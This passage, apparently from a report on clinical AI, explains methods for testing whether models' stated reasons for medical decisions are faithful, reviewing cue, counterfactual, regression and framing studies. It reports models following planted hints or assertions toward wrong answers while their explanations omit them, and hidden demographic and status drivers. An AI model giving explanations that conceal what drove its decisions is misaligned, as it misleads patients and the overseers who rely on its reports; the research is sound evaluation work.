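Removal tests can show that a cited fact had no effect on the decision, but they can't find a fact that influenced the decision and was left out of the stated reason. To find one, the hospital has to change facts that the model never mentioned, such as the woman's age, and somebody has to think of which facts to try.

Matton and colleagues used a second model, GPT-4o, to edit the questions. It listed the concepts in each question, whether or not the explanation cited them, and then rewrote the question with one concept removed or replaced. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version, which is enough for only a rough estimate of any one edit's effect. They therefore used a statistical model to pool the results, assuming that concepts of the same type, such as demographic details, have effects of similar size across questions. Pooling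 makes the estimates steadier, but it can understate an effect that is large in one question and absent in others.

The researchers also found an omission they had not been looking for. One non-medical question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which of them was generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the description was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently made them decline to choose. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, by far the largest in that question, but none of GPT-4o's explanations cited it. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches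 models to avoid potentially harmful answers.

The medical questions showed less sign of hidden bias. Patients' demographic details had little effect on the GPT models' answers, and the explanations rarely mentioned them, which is consistent with faithful explanations. Mismatches were more common for clinical tests, which tended to have large effects on the answers but appeared in only some explanations. These results come from the same 30 questions as before, and GPT-4o made occasional mistakes when editing them.

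*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports a more worrying result about demographics, from the same six models as in the removal study. The researchers put a sentence such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA questions, using six combinations of race and sex, and compared each answer with the answer to the original question. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Much of this may again be noise, because unedited runs in the table above departed from the usual answer about 12% of the time on average. MedGemma's answers changed in 16% of comparisons, against about 4% in unedited runs, so the added sentence probably did affect that model. But the cause may not have been race or sex. The software inserted an age of 45 whenever the case did not open with one, even when the patient was a newborn, and a contradiction in the text could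 change a model's answer by itself. The study does not report a faithfulness score, so its figures cover only changes in the answers, not whether the stated reasons were faithful.

### Planting a cue

A cue test adds a known cue to the case, so testers don't have to guess what a hidden driver might be. The hospital could add to the woman's record that her daughter sits on the hospital's board. Suppose the admission rate then rises from 70% to 90% and no rationale mentions the daughter. The rationales leave out something that drove some of the decisions, although nobody can tell which ones, because about 70 of every 90 admissions would have happened anyway.

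The usual score is the share of decisions changed by the cue whose stated reason mentions it. A reason code from the hospital's list would always score zero here, because none of the five codes covers family connections. Only the rationale could score above zero, unless the hospital added a code such as OTHER.

Cue tests of this kind go back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which Matton and colleagues describe as one of the first studies to document unfaithful explanations by language models. Turpin's team planted biases in prompts, including one involving the position of the right answer among the options, and found that the explanations hid the biases' influence.

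Afolabi and colleagues tested the position cue on newer models and found almost no effect. They showed each model three solved questions whose correct answer was always option B, followed by a question whose correct answer was elsewhere. The models chose B in 1% or 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned position, and this omission was accurate because position had hardly any influence. The researchers suggest that current models are less prone to this bias, or that MedQA questions are too easy to reveal it.

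A blunter cue had a huge effect. The researchers added a line to the same questions stating, as a hint, that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
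| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The prompt required two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer, so the models had not yet written an answer to defend when they left out the hint. The zeros may be slightly too low, because the researchers' software searched for particular phrases containing the word "hint" and would have missed a paraphrase. Obeying a hint is less shocking in a system trained to follow instructions than in a doctor, but leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse. A reader of ChatGPT-5's explanation would have seen a medical argument for the wrong option and no mention of the hint that had led to it.

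Claude's explanations did not help anyone identify which answers the hint had affected, even though they look better. Claude chose the hinted option 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

### Cues and reasoning models

When a model writes out a chain of thought, a tester can search that text as well as the stated reason. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) summarizes earlier work on general questions. Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models mention an influential hint more often than other models do, but Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the rate is often below 20%.

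Linzmayer and Elhadad tested three reasoning models on 8,627 medical questions: the small DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the larger gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4. They made two versions of each question by adding one sentence. In one version, the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and in the other it only said that this option was correct. The assertion misled the models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 21% of cases after the made-up claim and 49% after the assertion. For DeepSeek's model, the figures were 63% and 73%.

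The assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the planted answer 71 percentage points more often when it was credited to an authority, 53 points more often when no source was named, and 4 points more often when it came from the patient. A hospital that tested only remarks by patients could conclude that its model ignores cues, and later find that a consultant's note changes the model's answers.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 check whether the models' chains of thought and visible answers mentioned the cue in 1,153 of the questions, all with cues that named no source. Its judgments agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100. The chains of thought usually mentioned the cue, and only 2% to 6% of gpt-oss-120b's left it out. The visible answers mentioned it much less often, as the next table shows. The table's last column multiplies the two before it to give the share of all answers that followed the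 cue without mentioning it.

| Model | Cue | Answers that never mention the cue | Of these, share that chose the planted option | Silent and chose the planted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | False claim | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| | Assertion | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | False claim | 54% | 15% | 8% |
| | Assertion | 93% | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | False claim | 52% | 2% | 1% |
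| | Assertion | 87% | 61% | 53% |

If an answer didn't mention a false clinical claim, that was a fairly good sign that the model had disregarded it. But most of the answers that didn't mention an assertion had followed it. One likely reason is that a clinical claim can serve as an argument in a medical explanation, whereas "the prompt told me so" cannot. The hospital's reason codes resemble the visible answers in this respect, since every code names a respectable clinical or practical reason.

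A model can also mention a cue without admitting that it influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad counted a false claim as disclosed if any sentence in the answer restated it, even to reject it. This is a reasonable measure of openness, but it can overstate how often models correctly report what influenced their answers.

### Doctors given the same cue

People are suggestible too. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a study by Nadkarni and Omar at the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, gave doctors and models the same cues in short patient cases, each with four possible diagnoses. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days, most probably from a common respiratory infection. The cue is a recent trip to Nigeria, which suggests malaria. Physicians on the team had checked that the cue never made the diagnosis it suggested the most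 probable one.

On 21 such cases, 47 clinicians, eight of them medical students, chose the tempting diagnosis in 2.0% of responses without the cue and 27.8% with it. For 22 models tested in June 2026, the share rose from 1.4% to 84.9%. With the cue, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the tempting diagnosis least often (53.6% and 57.1%), and Gemma 4 26B chose it every time. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes to test them all under the same conditions, which may have made the stronger models look worse than they are in normal use.

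The cue also had an unusually large effect on the 21 cases. Over the full set of 100 cases, the 20 models in the main panel chose the tempting diagnosis 23.1% of the time without the cue and 57.9% with it. This is a rise of 35 points, compared with 87 points for the same models on the 21 cases. The gap between models and clinicians on the shared cases is real, but a cue shouldn't be expected to sway 85% of a model's diagnoses in general.

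Clinicians who picked the tempting diagnosis then had to choose a reason from a short list, which amounts to a human reason code. For the 157 such choices in cases with the cue, clinicians gave the reason "anchored on a case detail" 61% of the time and "judged most probable" 33% of the time. The cue must have caused roughly nine in ten of these choices, given how rarely clinicians made them without it, yet "judged most probable" does not acknowledge being swayed by a detail. That reason may still be faithful, because the trip to Nigeria may have made malaria seem the most probable diagnosis. Participants also had to give a reason only after this one wrong choice, so an alert participant might have taken the question as a sign that something had gone wrong.

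The comparison with the models' reasons is much less clear. The researchers searched 500 model outputs for each condition and type of prompt. When the cue was present and the prompt was neutral, 59.4% of the outputs mentioned the cue and 39.8% argued for the tempting diagnosis. The study's supplement describes short explanations, but the only output fields it lists are the letter of the chosen option and the name of the diagnosis. The search also found remarks about how common a disease is, which a diagnosis name could hardly contain, so the models must have written more than those two fields. The supplement doesn't give the instruction that produced this text or list the models that wrote it.

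Even with that settled, 59.4% would not measure faithfulness. The results don't separate outputs that chose the tempting diagnosis from those that avoided it, and an explanation can mention Nigeria to dismiss malaria. The search also reported a cue in 6.2% of texts whose cases had none.

### Asking the model what would change its decision

The hospital could let the model propose the edit by asking for the smallest change to the woman's record that would turn ADMIT into DECLINE. The model might reply that it would decline her if the bed raised her chance of survival by only two points. That reply is a prediction about the model's own decision rule, and the hospital can check whether it is right by making the change and running the case again.

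Deb Purkayastha and colleagues tested their six models on 150 MedQA questions. For each question, they took the first option that the model had not chosen and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the altered question. An attempt counted as valid if the model switched to that option and an automated judge found the change plausible and limited. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, and the other five models averaged about 18%.

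In one valid attempt, MedGemma had answered that a 50-kilogram man needed 1,500 units of the blood thinner heparin, and it doubled his weight to make 3,000 units the correct dose. In a failed attempt, the case was a young man with an inflamed bowel, and GPT-4o-mini changed the patient's sex to female to alter the expected biopsy finding, but its answer stayed the same.

The low success rate partly reflects the task. The researchers chose the target by its place in the list, so some targets may have been too remote from the case for any small change to lead to them. The judge was usually GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, and no clinician checked its verdicts.

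Passing the test can also mislead, because a model that follows sound medicine can pass on medical knowledge alone. MedGemma could double the man's weight by using the dose formula, and anyone with that formula could have predicted its new answer. A hospital would learn more from cases where the model departs from sound medicine. For example, it could ask the model whether it would have admitted the woman at 44, and then check.

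### What a passed test supports

If the hospital edits the woman's symptoms and admissions drop from 70% to 40%, over enough runs to rule out noise, the SEVERITY code passes the test. The code is then at least weakly faithful, but a feature the hospital didn't edit could have had a larger effect.

A model that attached SEVERITY to every admission would have passed too. To catch it, the hospital needs to include patients whom the model admits for another reason, such as a stable patient who would benefit greatly from a monitored bed, and check that the code changes. Similarly, a model that listed every detail of the record in its rationale would pass every cue test because it would mention every cue. The tester should therefore also include cues that don't affect the decision and count it as an error when the model cites them as reasons.

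If the hospital tests 20 randomly chosen decisions and all the codes pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 passes in a row. GPT-5.4 responded very differently to an authority and to a patient, which suggests that the result would apply only to patients and wordings like the ones tested.

Every test described here edits the patient's record but not the reason code, so a code can pass them all without having influenced the decision.

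## Recovering the decision rule from many decisions

Editing one patient's record can show what would have changed the decision about that patient. To learn how a model decides in general, researchers collect its decisions on many cases and estimate the decision rule from them. They can then compare each feature's influence on the decisions (its revealed weight) with the influence described in the model's output (its stated weight). Psychologists made this comparison for doctors' prescribing in the 1990s.

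### Fitting a rule

In real patient records, the sickest patients are often the ones with the most to gain from a monitored bed. A model that responded only to severity would also admit most of the patients who stood to benefit, so nobody could tell from the records whether severity or expected benefit drove its decisions. The hospital can separate the two by writing vignettes, short patient cases in which each feature varies independently. Three features that are either present or absent give eight combinations. The hospital submits each combination many times and records how often the model admits the patient.

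It then fits a logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights under which the recorded decisions are most probable. The weights add up to the log-odds of admission, the natural logarithm of P(ADMIT) / P(DECLINE). Suppose the regression gives this rule for an invented model, a different one from the model in the earlier tables:

log-odds of ADMIT = −1.0 + 2.0 × (severe) + 1.0 × (likely to benefit) + 0.2 × (wants admission)

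Each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. A severely ill patient who is likely to benefit and has expressed no wish gets −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. The formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2.0</sup>) converts this into a probability of 0.88. The full set of probabilities is:

| Patient | No stated wish | Wants admission |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and likely to benefit | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Severe only | 0.73 | 0.77 |
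| Likely to benefit only | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.27 | 0.31 |

For the patient with a 0.88 probability of admission, removing the expected benefit lowers the probability to 0.73, and removing the severity lowers it to 0.50. If the model admits her and returns EXPECTED_BENEFIT, the code is only weakly faithful, because expected benefit affected the decision but severity affected it more.

The same weight can change the probability of admission by different amounts. Expected benefit has a weight of 1.0 whether or not the patient is severely ill, but it adds 15 percentage points for a severely ill patient and 23 for one who is not. Researchers therefore often report odds ratios, which stay constant. A weight of 1.0 multiplies the odds of admission by e<sup>1.0</sup>, or 2.7, and a weight of 2.0 multiplies them by 7.4.

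With 100 runs of each combination, the standard error of each weight is about 0.17. That is small enough to establish the weights for severity and benefit, but the weight of 0.2 for the patient's wish could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need about 2,200 decisions in total for 0.2 to equal two standard errors. It should also write descriptions of several different patients for each combination, since rerunning a single text recovers the rule for that text only.

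The hospital can get stated weights by asking the model to divide 100 points among the three features. If the stated weights matched the revealed ones, the model would give about 63 points to severity, 31 to benefit and 6 to the patient's wish. The hospital can also count reason codes. If every code were strictly faithful, SEVERITY would accompany 67% of the admissions in this set and EXPECTED_BENEFIT 21%. If the model instead returned EXPECTED_BENEFIT for half of its admissions, at least 29% of admissions would carry a code that did not name the largest driver.

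### Drivers without a code

Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a GPT-5 chat model (gpt-5-chat-latest, as available on October 8, 2025). The model had to choose between two patients in seven scenarios, such as allocating a place on a home monitoring program or an early appointment at a specialty clinic. The prompt stated that both patients had identical clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. They differed in age, gender, race, grooming, occupation, connections at the hospital, public profile and history of donations. The researchers created profiles with every combination of these features and paired them, which gave 30,618 choices.

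Their regression had separate weights for the features of each patient and a term for the advantage of coming first in the prompt. These are some of the results, averaged over the two positions:

| Feature | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 |
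| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service work | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| Major donor | Never donated | 0.09 | −18.0 |
| High-status occupation | Hourly or service work | 0.06 | −19.5 |

The model treated rich and well-connected patients worse, whereas human staff often treat them better. But unemployed patients did slightly worse than those in hourly work, so the model did not simply favour the disadvantaged.

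The order of the two patients also had a large effect, with the model choosing the patient shown first 76.6% of the time. This probably explains why the changes in probability look modest beside the odds ratios. Starting from a 50% chance, an odds ratio of 16.48 would give an Indigenous patient a 94% chance of selection over a White one. The estimate was 81%, because in many pairs the order had already made one patient much more likely to be chosen.

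Random variation doesn't account for these effects. When Gandhi and Balas repeated an identical prompt 30 times for each scenario, 92.9% of the answers matched the most common choice. However, the model could not declare a tie, suggest drawing lots or refer the choice to a doctor, so even a weak preference could decide between two equal patients. The researchers acknowledge that this probably made the effects larger than they would be in practice.

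The model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100, and in 95.1% of comparisons the patient it chose had the higher score. The model produced the choice and the scores in a single answer, so their agreement shows only that the answer was internally consistent. The scores depended on the same irrelevant features as the choices did. Indigenous patients scored 16.9 points higher than White patients, and people in high-status jobs scored 16.7 points lower than hourly workers.

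Gandhi and Balas collected choices and scores but no reasons, so their study reveals undeclared factors behind the model's decisions but doesn't test whether the model would have reported them in a reason code. The invented hospital's list has no code for race, occupation or donations, and neither SEVERITY nor EXPECTED_BENEFIT could have explained why the model preferred one of two patients who were equal in both.

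### Ethical priorities

The features in a regression can also be ethical principles. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, estimated how much weight models give to four principles that doctors commonly use: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model and had physicians edit and approve them. Each dilemma ends in two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him.

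Each recommendation has a hidden score on each principle: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second recommendation's score from the first's gives a difference, Δ. If holding the patient violates autonomy and discharging him promotes it, the Δ for autonomy is −2. The regression is then

log-odds of the first recommendation = *w*<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>

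where the four *w*s are the decision-maker's weights for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The researchers put every case to twelve models ten times in January 2026, and to 25 US physicians once. They converted each set of weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The physicians as a group gave the most weight to autonomy, at 44%. GPT-5.2 gave it 6% and beneficence 68%, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 53% to nonmaleficence. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July 2026, gave beneficence about the same weight as GPT-5.2 did, at 69%, but gave autonomy twice as much, at 12%. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

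These shares depend heavily on the hidden scores. Eight physicians rescored the recommendations without seeing the original scores, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time on average. With the new scores in the regression, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle, although their decisions hadn't changed. The ranking of models by how closely they resembled the physicians changed less. A claim that a model "prioritises beneficence" is therefore less reliable than a claim that it decides differently from a group of doctors.

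Chandak and colleagues studied decisions because earlier research had found that models often act against the values they profess. They did not ask their twelve models to rank the principles, so the study has no stated priorities to compare with the revealed ones. They searched the models' written explanations, which on average mentioned 86% of the relevant principles, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. It is hard to tell which principle prevailed from an explanation that mentions nearly all of them, and the researchers did not check whether the models said more about the principles that weighed most in their decisions.

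*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), a small pilot, comes closer to comparing the influence models report with the influence on their decisions. Basu gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 one cancer case and one heart case, each with either no patient statement or one of twelve, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5, and reported whether the patient's values had influenced it. Three models always reported an influence and DeepSeek-R1 did 95% of the time, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Basu puts this at 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, although the study's sensitivity index implies 13% to 27%.

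Basu concludes that the models acknowledged patients' values without adjusting their recommendations to match, but the evidence for this is weak. A model's report that a patient's values influenced its recommendation is accurate even if the influence was small, and the models were not required to state its size. Some patient statements, such as a wish to be involved in the decision, give no reason to treat more or less aggressively. Each model also answered each version only once, so it is unknown how much the ratings would vary if the same version were repeated.

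### How well people describe their own rules

Doctors do not always know their own decision rules either. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues compared how general practitioners (GPs) said they prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs with how they actually did. Thirty-five GPs in the Plymouth area of England rated 130 imaginary patients on a computer. The patients varied in 13 ways, including cholesterol level and other risk factors for heart disease.

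Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, fitted a separate regression for each GP and found that doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain facts. Harries tested and rejected two explanations for this mismatch: that the doctors knew their real weights but could not put them into words, and that the regression had created the mismatch by assuming a simple additive rule. The GPs' stated policies were closer to the pattern of information they chose to look at than to the pattern they used.

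*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries and colleagues, 2000) later reported the same pattern in 30 GPs. It suggests that doctors may know what they attend to rather than what influences their decisions. A GP who checks every patient's weight could sincerely call it important even if it never changes a prescription. Something similar may happen when a model's rationale cites a prominent fact, such as the vital signs Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited in the anorexia question.

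Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people can report how much weight they give each factor in a decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) list a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson among the less favourable evidence. The best human result they know of is a correlation of about 0.80 between reported and actual weights, from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues.

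Evidence from choices about money is more encouraging. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people choose between two lotteries in each of 20 problems and then write how and why they had chosen. The researchers drew up 47 possible reasons, each with a formal rule that picks a lottery, such as preferring the one whose most probable outcome is better. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judged which reasons appeared in each report, in effect attaching reason codes to human decisions. In 95% of cases, the person had chosen the lottery that most of the identified reasons favoured.

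That figure does not establish that the reasons caused the choices. People wrote their reports after choosing, so someone who had picked a lottery on impulse could still have found a reason in the numbers that fitted. In a stricter test, the researchers used the reasons in some of the reports to predict choices they had set aside, and compared the results with predictions from reasons inferred from choices alone. Predictions from the reported reasons were up to 3.5 percentage points better, depending on how the researchers grouped the data, and used fewer distinct reasons. So the reports contained some information about how people decide that the choices didn't, though the advantage was small.

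### Models with known weights

A model's account of its own decision rule is hard to check when nobody knows the rule in advance. Plunkett and colleagues therefore trained known preferences into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and then asked the models about them. The choices were purchases, not medical decisions, made by 100 invented shoppers who each had one kind of item to buy. "Macbeth", for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 of each shopper's choices without showing them the weights.

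The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each shopper and used logistic regression to recover the weights they were using. These correlated closely with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini). In separate conversations, so that the models could not look back at their own choices, the researchers asked how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlations between these stated weights and the revealed ones were:

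| Weights | Model | Before training in self-description | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the model | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The original models' answers, without the trained preferences, were almost unrelated to the revealed weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what shoppers want cannot explain the 0.54 and 0.50. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the regression rather than the reports, because 50 choices are few for estimating five weights.

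The researchers produced the second column of results by giving the models examples of correct self-descriptions for half of the shoppers and testing them on the other half. The lower rows of the table cover 100 new shoppers for whom the models had learned no special preferences. Training improved the descriptions there too, which is promising because a hospital's model would also use weights that nobody had deliberately set. But the models could have described some of these preferences using common sense, since a model that prefers large condos can also guess that large condos are popular. The training may also have taught the models to use the reporting scale more consistently.

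Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to act on a weight might also have made it more likely to state that weight when asked. For a hospital, the accuracy of the reports matters more than the mechanism behind them, but the task differs from producing a reason code, which explains a single decision. The models described a general rule in answer to a direct question, and a model that can describe its weights may still leave the largest one out of its rationale for a particular decision. The results may also not hold for newer models.

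### Where an estimated rule falls short

A regression that only adds up separate weights can misrepresent a model that responds to a combination of features. Suppose another invented model admits 90% of patients who are both severely ill and likely to benefit, and 10% of everyone else. Neither feature makes a difference alone, but the regression would give each a weight of about 2.9 and predict admission for 19% of patients who have only one of them. The hospital can fix this by adding an interaction, a term that equals 1 only when both features are present. The two separate weights then fall to 0 and the interaction gets a weight of 4.4. Testing every interaction quickly becomes impractical, since eight features make 28 pairs. Gandhi and Balas estimated only separate effects, so we cannot tell from their results whether the penalty for a high-status job depended on the patient's race.

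A regression also cannot estimate the weight of a feature that never varies. If every vignette described a 74-year-old, the constant (−1.0 in the first invented rule) would absorb the effect of age. Features that the model infers can also distort the estimated weights. In the study by Gandhi and Balas, high-status jobs counted against patients most heavily when the resource was financial support from a hospital foundation. The researchers suggest that the model may have inferred from the job that the patient needed money less, despite the statement that needs were equal. If so, the estimated weight on occupation partly reflects inferred wealth.

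Even a well-estimated rule is an average over the cases it was fitted to. If a model relied on severity in heart failure and on expected benefit in sepsis, a regression on both groups together would give both features moderate weights and describe neither group correctly. Similarly, in the lottery study, Fuławka and colleagues found that people's reasons varied more than ten times as much between problems as between people. Knowing someone's reasons on other lotteries predicted their choices no better than knowing everyone's average reasons. The hospital would therefore need to fit separate rules for different kinds of patient, and for each frame if the wording of the records varies. To check the reason code for one decision, it would still need to edit that patient's record.

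## How framing changes medical decisions by language models

A decision rule fitted to one wording of the hospital's records may not hold for another. The survival and mortality versions of the woman's record contain the same facts, so a model that admitted her under only one of them would be responding to the wording alone. Many studies of "framing" also change the facts, the available answers or the person asking, so a changed decision in those studies can't be attributed to the wording alone.

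### Two descriptions of the same facts

Strictly speaking, two descriptions are frames of the same case if a reader can work out each from the other, as with the woman's chance of surviving and her chance of dying.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of framing in 1981. In it, a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) summarize the usual finding that people tend to prefer the sure program in this wording, but tend to gamble when the sure program is described as letting 400 people die. In 1982, McNeil and colleagues applied the question to medicine by describing the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer as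 chances of either surviving or dying.

If a model decides differently under two equivalent descriptions, at least one of the decisions is a mistake, unless the facts favour neither option. Even then, patients would get different care because of a choice of words. However, people sometimes convey information through their wording, which software filling in a template does not. For example, a doctor who writes that her patient may die could be signalling a worry that is not reflected in the numbers.

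### Other changes called framing

Researchers also use the word for four changes that go beyond equivalent wording. The examples below are variations on the invented bed case.

| Change | Example | Is a different decision a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | "10 in 100 die" replaces "90 in 100 survive" | Yes, unless the options are equally good |
| Added information | The record now mentions a recent fall | Only if the decision moves further than the new fact justifies |
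| Different options | The model may also choose an ordinary bed with hourly checks | Not if the new option is better than the old ones, but yes if its presence makes the model switch from ADMIT to DECLINE |
| Different speaker or mood | The patient writes the request herself and says she is frightened | Not if she is expressing a preference that ought to count |
| Social pressure | A senior doctor orders the model to decline | Yes, if the order comes with no medical reason |

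In the study by Nadkarni and Omar, for example, the trip to Nigeria was added information. It made malaria more likely, so a model should have considered it and erred only if it ranked malaria above a more probable diagnosis.

### Chances of success and chances of failure

Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,880 prompts to test whether equivalent wordings change a model's recommendation. Each scenario gave either the chance of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the matching chance of not getting it. The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). It switched between yes and no in only 42 comparisons (0.63%). In the rest, it changed to or from "uncertain".

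Giving the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the model's answer from uncertain to no in 1,301 comparisons and from yes to uncertain in another 681. Together, these shifts towards a less favourable view of the proposed action make up 92% of all the changes.

GPT-4o-mini was the least stable model, changing its recommendation 63% of the time. The other six ranged from 22% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 33% (GPT-5). Random variation explains only a small part of these changes. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. Two runs disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when the wordings were opposite.

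A quarter of the scenarios were about healthcare, but the study pools all four fields, so the rate for medical advice alone could be higher or lower. The medical prompts also gave very little detail. In one, a doctor has recommended a treatment for "a chronic condition", with a 60% chance of a positive outcome, and the model has to say what to do. The prompt doesn't name the condition, the side effects or the alternatives. "Uncertain" is a sensible answer to that, and a model given a full record might give it less often and so change its answers less.

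The invented hospital's format has no "uncertain" option. A model that would otherwise choose it has to write ADMIT or DECLINE, so some of the changes that Zhang and colleagues counted as hesitation could become reversals. The 0.63% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often rewording would change the hospital's decisions.

### A sure loss or a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand did force a choice between two options, and found much larger effects. They adapted the 1981 problem into four scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, a safe option keeps a third of what is at stake, and a risky one keeps either everything or nothing. They wrote each scenario once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, and gave both versions to six models in November 2026, 30 times each.

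Models could sometimes read a few "information cards" about the options before choosing, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and how the gap between the two wordings changed when the model could read cards. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
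|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The cards may make most models look less sensitive to wording largely because most cards counted against the gamble. Under the gain wording, the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so the cards could hardly raise that rate. Under the loss wording there was more room for it to rise, and GPT-4.1's rate went from 38% to 96% with four cards. The gap between the two wordings would shrink in this way even if a model were as sensitive to wording as before but now had good reasons to play safe. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the cards may favour the safe choice, and that part of the narrowing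 from no cards to two may come from a change in the prompt's format.

Gaps of this size may not carry over to hospital decisions. Only the outbreak scenario concerns health, and it is a public policy choice. The woman with heart failure could live or die with or without the monitored bed, so her case has no sure outcome to compare with a gamble. The models are also old, and the researchers switched off Gemini's reasoning. They cite another 2026 study, by Ge and colleagues, in which wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models, each changed their advice in about a third of the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made.

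### Putting both numbers in the record

A hospital can keep the wording from varying. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 32 conversational scenarios by replacing either version of the probability with a standard sentence that gives both, for example that the chance of a positive outcome is 60% and the chance of not getting one is 40%. The share of comparisons in which the recommendation changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the noise floor. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing reduced the share only to 22.8%.

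The first result is close to guaranteed, because replacing both versions with the standard sentence makes the two prompts identical. Any remaining difference is noise. The hospital now gives the model only one wording, but the model is still as sensitive to wording as it was before.

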